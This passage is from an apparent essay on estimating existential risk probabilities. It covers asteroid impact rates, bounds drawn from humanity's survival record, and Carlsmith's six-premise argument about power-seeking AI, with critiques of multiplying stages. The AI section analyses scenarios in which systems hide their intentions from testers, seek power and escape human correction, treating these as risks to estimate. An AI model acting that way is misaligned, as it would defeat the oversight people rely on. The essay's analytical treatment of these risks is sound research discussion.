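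This is consistent with the allocation rule of Elga and colleagues, because their rule covers how to divide a given safety budget, while Thorstad's argument is about how big that budget should be compared with spending on, for example, global poverty. Both calculations apply when a project tackles only one risk among several. According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, a published estimate of the value of biosecurity left out all non-biological risks. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics make up about a fifth of the total risk, so removing 1 per cent of the pandemic risk lowers the total by only about 0.2 per cent. In the simple model, this makes the work a fifth as valuable as it would be if pandemics were the only threat.

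Thorstad allows that some projects may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today alone. Claims of much greater value depend on a number that nobody can measure. In Thorstad's table, if the danger lasts two centuries, changing the assumed later risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 makes the same action a hundred times more valuable. Arvo Muñoz Morán has extended the model to cover more complicated patterns of risk and growth, with an interactive notebook for testing how much each assumption matters.

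## Odds calculated from physical and historical records

Calculating humanity's overall odds of survival requires a probability for each threat, but most threats have no past cases to count. Asteroid impact is the main exception. Small rocks hit the Earth constantly, telescopes can spot many of the larger ones years in advance, and their orbits follow well-understood laws.

### How often asteroids hit

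Nobody has observed a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth, so astronomers infer how often it happens from other evidence. Telescopes can detect asteroids down to about a metre across. Smaller ones become visible only when they burn up as fireballs, and *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) uses records of these fireballs to calibrate its estimate of the asteroid population. For larger sizes, astronomers count the asteroids found in surveys and add an estimate of how many were missed. They base this estimate partly on how often a telescope detects an asteroid that is already in the catalogue. If nearly all the asteroids it detects are known, few remain to be found.

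The next step is to multiply the number of asteroids by the average chance that each one hits the Earth in a given year. The US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) estimates that about 940 near-Earth objects are wider than a kilometre, and cites an average collision rate of 1.6 per billion years for each. The product is about 1.5 chances in a million per year, or one impact every 670,000 years, which is close to the figure in the council's table.

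| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Scale of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 200 years | Explosion in the air |
| 50 m | 2,000 years | Local |
| 140 m | 30,000 years | Regional |
| 300 m | 100,000 years | Continental |
| 1 km | 700,000 years | Possible global catastrophe |
| 5 km | 30 million years | Global catastrophe |
| 10 km | 100 million years | Mass extinction |

Even these figures are rough. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of five million asteroids, nearly all more than 140 metres wide, each followed for 150 years. Three hit the Earth. About 22,800 such asteroids are thought to exist, which implies one impact about every 11,000 years. The researchers estimated their uncertainty by repeating the calculation with two and four hits, which gives a range of about 8,000 to 17,000 years. That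 range is too narrow, because a count of three is statistically compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 hits.

Nugent and colleagues also list earlier estimates, starting in 1941, that range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 per year. Two of the most recent are 1 in 25,000. The modern figures broadly agree with those from the 1950s, when astronomers knew of far fewer asteroids, so the researchers infer that the undiscovered ones are "known unknowns" with orbits much like those of catalogued asteroids. They make an exception for objects from other solar systems, of which astronomers had found only two.

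### What the surveys changed

Astronomers estimate the risk from undiscovered asteroids by treating each one as a random member of the population. Once they know an asteroid's orbit, they can work out whether it will hit Earth in the next century. It almost always won't, and they remove it from the estimate. The National Research Council calls the danger from the remaining objects the "residual risk".

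By 2010, the Spaceguard Survey, ordered by the US Congress, had found nearly 85 per cent of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, none of them a threat within a century. This cut the expected number of deaths from impacts from more than 1,000 a year to 91. These are averages over many thousands of years, in most of which nobody dies. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), 874 asteroids wider than a kilometre have been found and about 50 remain. The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete, with 11,373 over 140 metres found and about 14,000 remaining. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find these. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) puts its expected cost at $1.6 billion and the operating time it will need to meet its goal at 10 to 12 years.

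The expected number of deaths is much less certain than the impact rates, because it depends on what a large impact would do. The model behind the figure of 91 assumes that an asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide would kill a tenth of the world's population and one 10 kilometres wide would kill everybody. The council admits that nobody knows where the threshold for global catastrophe lies, or whether there is a sharp one. Comets on very long orbits made up less than 1 per cent of the original risk, but they may account for most of the risk that remains once the asteroid surveys are finished, and there would be a few years' warning at most before one hit.

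The council compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing the street, but if astronomers found an asteroid on course for the Earth, somebody would still have to deflect it. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid moon about 150 metres wide and changed its speed by 2.6 millimetres per second, which would be enough to matter if done years or decades before an impact. But The Washington Times (2026) reported that no way of deflecting a threatening asteroid was ready for use. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the risk depends crucially on the chance of a successful deflection, for which there is no reliable data.

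### The odds for asteroid 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is an example of how these odds change as observations come in. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, and automated systems soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It is about 60 metres wide, so it could have devastated a city but posed no threat to humanity's survival.

The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1 per cent in late January 2025. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimate rose to 2.3 per cent in February and then, after a week in which the full moon made the asteroid too hard to see, to 3.1 per cent on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations brought it down to 1.5 per cent the next day and 0.28 per cent the day after. Within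 a week of the peak it was 0.004 per cent. A separate estimate by the European Space Agency (ESA) peaked at 2.8 per cent.

ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a well-understood pattern. Astronomers can only estimate a range of positions for an asteroid years from now. Suppose this range is a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with every position equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres across, so if it lies on the line, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. Further observations shorten the line again, probably leaving the Earth off it, in which case the chance falls to zero.

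The 3.1 per cent estimate was not necessarily a mistake or a false alarm. If astronomers tracked a hundred asteroids whose impact odds had each reached 3 per cent, they should expect the odds to fall to zero for about 97 and rise to 100 per cent for about three. The odds for Apophis, an asteroid several times wider than 2024 YR4, nearly reached 3 per cent in December 2004. According to Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, that alert lasted only a few days, until somebody found archived images of Apophis taken three months before its discovery.

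As the range of possible positions for 2024 YR4 narrowed to exclude the Earth, the Moon took up more of it, and the chance of a lunar impact rose from 0.8 to 4.3 per cent. The asteroid was by then too faint for telescopes on the ground, but the James Webb Space Telescope observed it twice in February 2026. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) report in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that these observations reduced the uncertainty in its 2032 position by a factor of 32. The asteroid will miss the centre of the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres and cannot hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

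### The record of human survival

Adding up the risks from known hazards leaves out the unknown ones. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids this problem by starting from how long humanity has lasted, since our ancestors had to survive every natural danger, known or unknown.

If the risk of extinction is *r* in each year, the product rule gives the chance of surviving *T* years as (1 − *r*) to the power *T*. When *r* is small, this is close to the exponential function exp(−*rT*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been 1 in 10,000, *rT* would be 20, and the chance of lasting this long would be exp(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. A lower risk is far more plausible. At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance is still only about one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it is one in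 ten.

The researchers are almost certain that the risk is below 1 in 14,000 and modestly confident that it is below 1 in 87,000. Using an older starting point lowers these limits.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Upper limit on annual risk, modest confidence | Upper limit, near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
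| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row is the most debatable, because the genus survived while several species in it, such as *Homo erectus*, died out.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. A species with an annual extinction risk of 1 in a million would survive 200,000 years about 82 per cent of the time, and one with a risk of 1 in a billion almost always would, so our survival is weak evidence for one over the other. Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks is about 1 in a million per year. That is only just below the modest-confidence limit for the whole genus, so the true risk could be much lower without conflicting with the record.

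Other records are consistent with the limits. The highest estimate that the researchers cite for the typical extinction rate of mammals is 1.8 per million species per year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Mass extinctions, including lesser ones, have occurred about once every 30 million years. One recent estimate is that very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, but this doesn't contradict the limits. At that rate humans have lived through about a dozen, so most such eruptions cannot be enough to wipe us out.

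### The anthropic shadow

One objection to estimating risk from our own survival is that any species that examines its past will find that it has survived, however dangerous that past was. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow". If intelligent life needs ten million years without a major asteroid impact to evolve, then every intelligent species will find ten million years without one in its past, and will learn nothing from them about how common impacts are.

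Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits. They assumed that after a species appears, it must take a further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own record. In their simplest model, this step has the same small chance of happening every year. However slow the step is, the near-certain limit weakens only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the modest one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

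The reason is that a high risk leaves little time. Suppose species typically die out after 1,000 years, while science takes a million years on average to develop. A few lucky species will develop science anyway, but nearly all of them will have a record of only a thousand years or so when they do. A species with a 200,000-year record is probably not one of them.

The objection is much stronger if science cannot arise early. If it always takes exactly 195,000 years, every species that studies its past will have survived at least that long, and only the remaining 5,000 years count as evidence. The modest limit then weakens to about 1 in 2,200 per year. The researchers find this implausible. They give the chance of surviving 200,000 years at an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 200 million (their formula gives 1 in 500 million). For selection to hide that risk, the early development of science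 would have to be even less likely. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If the timing varied that much between human groups, it was probably not fixed.

The need for the correction is also open to dispute. A patient who wakes up after an operation could not have observed her own death, but waking up is still evidence that the operation was safe, because safe operations leave more patients alive to wake up. Similarly, a low risk of extinction makes it more likely that someone will be around to study the record, so the existence of observers is evidence of low risk. The corrected formula leaves out this evidence because it takes the existence of observers as given. Philosophers disagree about when this is right, and those who reject it can treat humanity's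 long survival as evidence of low risk without the correction.

### Why the record says little about new technology

The survival record covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. For nuclear weapons, which have existed for about eighty years, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 35 per year, with modest confidence. A risk that high would make extinction within a century more than 90 per cent likely, so the limit rules out almost no estimate that anyone holds. Humanity has no record of surviving alongside AI systems more capable than people, so the formula cannot be applied to them.

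Some dangers are only partly natural, such as a new disease that can spread further by air travel than it could have in the Stone Age. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explain that the old limits are still a little useful for these dangers. Anyone who claims that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times using the strictest limit.

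The researchers conclude that human activity probably poses a greater risk than nature, but their evidence for the human risk is much weaker. They combine two guesses. President Kennedy said the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even", and the researchers suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. This puts the risk for 1962 at more than four times their near-certain limit on natural risk.

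### The reference-class problem

The frequency of past events can support a credence about a new event only if the past cases, called a reference class, are similar enough to it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class. They accept that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct class. A car insurer can group drivers by city, age or type of car, and its estimates might differ by only about 20 per cent between groupings. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented in 2015, but that forecasters could still have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements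 or forced currency conversions.

People have tried to estimate the risk from AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these reference classes helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. The comparisons also conflict. Mammal species rarely die out in any given century, which suggests a tiny risk, but many of those that died out recently did so because of humans, a more intelligent species, which suggests a larger one. Choosing between these comparisons requires a view about how AI will behave, which the reference class was supposed to provide.

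Narayanan and Kapoor regard asteroids as an exception because they are a purely physical system, in which scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones. titotal uses terrorism to show how badly such extrapolation can fail elsewhere. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found that deaths per attack followed a power law, meaning that the frequency of attacks falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the death toll. Extrapolating to a death toll equal to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years.

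titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation runs for another seven. If the line curved downwards even slightly, the true chance could be a thousand times lower or less. The slope also varied over the period, with an exponent between 1.5 and 3. Over seven orders of magnitude, a change of just 0.5 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of about 3,000. New weapons could make the trend irrelevant altogether.

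Asteroid sizes don't follow a perfect power law. The National Research Council reports that a simple curve fitted the smallest and largest asteroids, but later surveys found fewer of intermediate size than it predicted, which lowered the estimated rate of some impacts by a factor of two or three. Astronomers could correct the curve because they can count large asteroids before any of them hits. Estimates of how often terrorist attacks would kill a billion people can't be corrected this way, because nobody can count such attacks in advance.

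A similar extrapolation for AI would be based on even less data. titotal notes that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. Such a trend would also describe the systems that caused those deaths, whereas people who fear extinction from AI worry about systems that do not exist yet.

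## Estimates built by multiplying steps

When a catastrophe has no past cases to count, people can estimate its probability by splitting it into events that would all have to happen, estimating the chance of each, and multiplying. This again uses the product rule, but for the stages of one threat instead of for several threats, so each estimate has to assume that the earlier events have happened. People who use this method hope that the smaller questions are easier to judge, and that those who disagree about the total can find which step they disagree about.

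### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It examines the worry that more money, computing power or influence would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. A system with faulty goals might therefore try to take power from people and stop them from correcting it. Carlsmith breaks the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises.

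The table gives his figures beside two later sets of answers. Open Philanthropy published comments from twelve outside reviewers, ten of whom gave a probability for every premise, and later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters the same questions. Each percentage assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
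|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 25–90% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20–100% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1–90% | 58% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
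| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–100% | 40% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **0.00002–69%** | **1%** |

The first figure comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which the report doesn't explain in detail. On the second premise, he expects planning and an understanding of power to be useful for many jobs, but puts a 20 per cent chance on collections of specialised systems doing those jobs instead.

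He finds the third premise much harder to judge. He thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that never sought power in any situation. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it encounters, and training against visible power-seeking might achieve that. Ordinary testing should also expose many unsafe systems before release, unless the systems are hiding their intentions. He thinks such deception is possible but requires a fairly specific pattern of incentives.

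If the third premise is true, somebody will be tempted to use unsafe systems, so he raises the fourth figure back to 65 per cent. He doesn't put it higher mainly because he expects smaller accidents to alarm people first. He gives the fifth premise only 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of humanity losing control for good. He admits he has thought little about the sixth.

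Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his premises gives 5.1 per cent. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises exactly, such as one caused by systems that somebody built out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He calls the figures subjective and unstable. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. Using low values for every premise gave about 1 per cent, and using high values gave about 40 per cent.

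In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Modest changes would be enough, since raising the first five figures to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, none by more than 12 points, doubles the product. AI has also advanced quickly since 2021, and anyone who now regards the first premise as settled would get 7.9 per cent by multiplying the other five original figures.

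### What the reviewers disagreed about

The reviewers' overall estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. The lowest, 0.00002 per cent, is from David Thorstad, who gave the third premise a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the fifth 1 in 200. The highest, 77 per cent, is from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is the product of his figures for a shorter, three-premise version of the argument, which he preferred in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

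Splitting the question up helped show where people differed. Leopold Aschenbrenner reached 0.5 per cent partly because he gave the last premise only even odds. He thought AI systems that escaped correction would probably have values only slightly different from ours, or possibly better ones. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far less worried about the rest. They thought unsafe systems were likely to be tempting to deploy, but that people would probably regain control after a disaster. They gave the last premise 40 per cent, but this is a different sort of disagreement because whether a permanent loss of human control would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question.

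Some overall estimates don't match the product of the estimates for each step. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2 per cent, but they gave 1 per cent for all six together. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was inconsistent, because the median of a set of products generally differs from the product of the medians. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave six figures that multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. One of his objections to the report was that its method gives answers that are too low.

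### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". In the usual example, the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and gave him even odds of surviving each one. That put Trump's chance at about 2 per cent, but he won the nomination.

Soares thinks that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain avoid extreme probabilities and give each step something like 50 per cent, so the answer depends mostly on the number of steps. Six steps at 50 per cent give 1.6 per cent, and three give 12.5 per cent. The report's 5 per cent lies between the two, and he suspects that it results from the form of the argument.

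Since multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, any error must be in the numbers people put in. They may treat a step as necessary when the catastrophe could happen without it. They may also fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had come true. If Trump had already survived three stages that were supposed to finish him, he was probably a better campaigner than Silver thought, and so had better than even odds of surviving the fourth. Soares therefore argues that probabilities should become more extreme towards the end of a chain. To check himself, he put rough figures on all six of the report's premises. He got 69 per cent, compared with the 77 per cent he had reached with three, and took the difference as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

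The same mechanism can exaggerate a risk if somebody splits *survival* into steps. Suppose that 24 things must all go right for humanity to keep control of AI. Giving each a 95 per cent chance sounds optimistic, but the chance that all of them go right is only 29 per cent. Anyone who believes that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of success must give each one 99.6 per cent, which sounds reckless. Listing 24 routes to disaster and giving each a 5 per cent chance is the same calculation. In both cases, it can be a mistake to treat the items as independent. For example, an image generator has to learn to draw hands, birds and pleasing combinations of colours, but training that improves one usually improves the others.

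Soares recommends writing out one chain of steps for catastrophe and another for survival. In his example of a survival chain, humanity must have at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem must be fairly easy, and the research community must be competent. Giving these conditions chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent and multiplying them yields a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. He uses these numbers as an illustration, not as his own estimates, to show that a survival argument can look just as modest as the report's argument for catastrophe and yet imply fifteen times the risk.

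In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith objected that humanity doesn't strictly need all three of these things, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. He thinks some claims really do have many parts, such as the claim that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Others don't, so no rule about the number of steps can be right for every claim. A good estimate depends on finding the real divisions in a claim. If one hidden factor, such as Trump's talent for campaigning, drives several steps, it should be its own step.

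Carlsmith also warns that using fewer steps, or guessing the total directly, can hide how many things have to happen. He tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gives about 5 per cent. If Soares is right about how people choose their numbers, the shorter version should have given a higher total. But this is a weak test, because Carlsmith deliberately kept his figures consistent between the two versions and was already used to thinking in six premises.

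The charge that Carlsmith treated optional steps as necessary does not seem very damaging, because almost any story in which AI takes power from humanity includes most of his premises. The charge that his later figures are too low is more serious, especially for the fifth premise. Soares argues that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to take power from humanity. Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy with this argument and was thinking of revising his 40 per cent estimate for that premise.

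### Froolow's model and the choice of average

A single figure for each step also hides how unsure people are about it. To deal with this, a health economist who writes as Froolow built a model in 2022 for an essay contest about AI risk. It uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. The usual calculation multiplies best guesses for several factors and predicts many civilisations. But some of the factors are so uncertain that there is a good chance no others exist, even though the average number is high.

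Froolow surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey used a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed advanced AI would be invented, set no deadline, and separated AI that escapes control from AI that people misuse. For each step separately, the model picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied these answers to get an estimate of the risk, and repeated the process to produce 5,000 estimates.

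Multiplying the typical answer for each step gave a risk of 18.7 per cent. About half of the simulated estimates were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty was 50 per cent or more. Multiplication skews the estimates this way because a single low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can offset it. For example, four steps at 60 per cent, one at 10 per cent and one at 100 per cent give a risk of 1.3 per cent.

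Froolow summarised the 5,000 estimates as a risk of 1.6 per cent, using the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each risk to odds, multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same estimates is 9.65 per cent, about six times as high.

The commenters who defended the arithmetic mean had the better argument. Suppose you win a game only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2 or 98 per cent of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1 or 49 per cent, so over many such games you would win a quarter of the time, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 per cent. Anyone who relied on it would refuse a bet that paid $80 for a win and cost $20 for a loss, even though this bet makes $5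 on average.

Froolow's results show the same problem. In 7.6 per cent of the simulations, the risk was above 35 per cent. If that share is the chance that we live in such a world, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so the total can't be 1.6 per cent. Taking the geometric mean of odds amounts to averaging log odds, which can also rank a worse project above a better one. The method has serious defenders as a way to pool several forecasters' answers to the same question, but averaging over possible worlds is a different task.

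The 1.6 per cent estimate also depended heavily on a few very low answers. When a commenter asked what would happen without the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, Froolow reran the model and the geometric mean rose to about 7 per cent, mostly because the very low answers were gone.

Froolow cared more about the spread of the results than about any average, and the spread matters for some decisions. Suppose a house has an average fire risk of 10 per cent a year, but only because a careless electrician may have wired it. Houses wired by that electrician have a 50 per cent risk, while other houses have a risk of about 1 per cent. The average is the right basis for pricing insurance today. But the owner would benefit from finding out who did the wiring, and the average alone doesn't show that benefit. Froolow similarly argued for more research into whether the risk from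 AI is high or low, and especially into whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power.

### How correlation changes the answer

Froolow's method of drawing each step from a different person assumes that the answers to different steps are unrelated. Much depends on this assumption. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. If the steps vary independently, anywhere from zero to six of them can have the higher value.

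| Steps at 0.9 | Chance of this combination | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.0009% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.008% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% |

The median risk is 0.07 per cent, but the mean is 1.6 per cent, more than twenty times higher. Over half of the mean comes from the last row, which has only a 1 in 64 chance of being true. The mean matches Froolow's headline figure only by coincidence, because that figure was a geometric mean.

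The forum post *power seeking ai and existential risk* reports a similar simulation of 100,000 trials, in which each of the six probabilities could be anything between 0.1 and 0.9. The average risk was again 1 to 2 per cent, and the highest was about 53 per cent. Any six independent probabilities that average 50 per cent have a mean product of 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent, so this result contains no information about AI.

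Now suppose that the six steps move together, so that either all are 0.1 or all are 0.9. Each step on its own is unchanged, with an average of 50 per cent. But the risk is now 53 per cent half the time and one in a million the other half, so the mean is 27 per cent.

Correlation has multiplied the mean risk by 17, far more than changing any one step could. If the steps are independent, proving that one of them is certain to happen only doubles the mean, to 3.1 per cent. A 10 per cent chance that the steps all move together, with a 90 per cent chance that they are independent, raises the mean more, to 4.1 per cent. Asking what the steps have in common is therefore probably more useful than deciding whether the third step deserves 40 or 50 per cent.

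The example also shows how to fill in a chain correctly. When all six steps move together, the first has a 50 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, the higher value is probably the true one, so the chance of the second step rises to 82 per cent. The third then has a chance of 89 per cent, and the last three about 90 per cent each. These figures multiply to 27 per cent, the correct result. A forecaster who committed the multiple-stage fallacy by writing 50 per cent for every step would get 1.6 per cent.

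Real estimates fall somewhere between the two extremes. For the ten reviewers who answered every question, multiplying each person's answers and then averaging the products gives 17 per cent. Averaging the answers to each premise first and then multiplying gives 7.6 per cent. The second figure is lower because the same people tended to be optimistic or pessimistic about several premises at once, and averaging each premise separately loses that pattern. Froolow found a similar gap when a commenter raised the point. The average was about 17 per cent when the model kept each respondent's answers together, and 9.65 per cent when it mixed answers from different respondents.

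Froolow conceded that correlation was the model's greatest weakness, but thought an error of this size was tolerable when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. That is reasonable if the aim is only to learn whether the risk is nearer to 1 per cent or to 0.001 per cent. It is less reasonable when applied to the essay's claim that most people overestimate the risk, because half of the apparent drop in the average came from mixing the answers.

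It is harder to say how strongly the steps are linked in reality. Reviewers may be consistently gloomy because they have noticed a common cause or just because they are gloomy by temperament, and their answers look the same either way. Carlsmith and Soares discussed several possible common causes. If AI improves very suddenly, for example, developers have less time to find faults, governments have less time to react, and one system is more likely to gain a decisive lead. General incompetence in governments and companies would also make several steps more likely. But Carlsmith saw no obvious reason why the technical difficulty of making AI safe should depend on how soon AI arrives or how well society responds. If he is right, treating all six steps as moving together would greatly overstate the risk.

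A better model would include each common cause as a separate question, as he advises. In the example, one would take the 50 per cent chance that the world is one where the steps are likely, and multiply it by the 53 per cent risk in such a world. For AI, one could estimate the later steps once for sudden progress and once for gradual progress, then average the two results, weighted by how likely each kind of progress is. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project takes a broader approach and maps how the questions depend on each other. It multiplies probabilities where several things must all happen and adds them where there are alternative routes.

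Such models still need somebody's judgement for every number, and they need more numbers than a simple chain. They can also leave out whatever nobody has thought of, including the possibility that the whole argument is mistaken. Carlsmith restated his argument in 2025, again as a series of premises leading to a catastrophe by 2070. Any chain of single figures allows for common causes only if the person filling it in remembers to raise the later figures.

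## How past engineering risk figures compared with events

Engineers have long assessed accidents that had not happened by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to them, as Carlsmith did for AI. We can't yet check his estimate against events, but some of the machines engineers assessed ran for decades, so we can compare the early figures with their accident records.

### The Space Shuttle

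The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the accident, that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

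NASA flew 135 Space Shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about one loss for every 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At a risk of 1 in 100, it would have been 39 per cent.

The managers had data that should have made them more cautious. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer at the launch site, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. He thought great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant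 that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Officials also took past flights as proof of safety. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On one flight it eroded a third of a ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". A leak in one of these joints destroyed *Challenger*. Feynman objected to the claimed safety factor because the design called for no erosion, so any erosion meant that nobody understood how the joint was behaving.

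After 30 years of flights, NASA recalculated the early risk. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used a detailed model that included what the agency had learned from both accidents. It put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. An earlier version, in a press report that collectSPACE reposted, gave 1 in 9 for the first nine flights, so even the hindsight figure is rough. If 1 in 12 is about right, the engineers were also too optimistic, and NASA was lucky, because at that risk per flight the chance of safely completing the 24 missions before *Challenger* was only about 12 per cent.

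Benjamin and colleagues also estimated the risk that a careful analysis would have found just before the *Challenger* launch, using only what people knew then. The actual risk was about five times higher than this estimate. Most of the difference came from the two hazards that later destroyed Shuttles, booster failure and debris striking the vehicle during ascent. This is a serious error, but much smaller than the error in the managers' figure, which was wrong by a factor of thousands.

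Later studies still underestimated the risk. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding blame this largely on models that count hardware failures, such as those of valves and pumps, and miss the human mistakes that begin most launch failures. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had typed an exponent in the flight software as zero instead of one, and nobody caught it.

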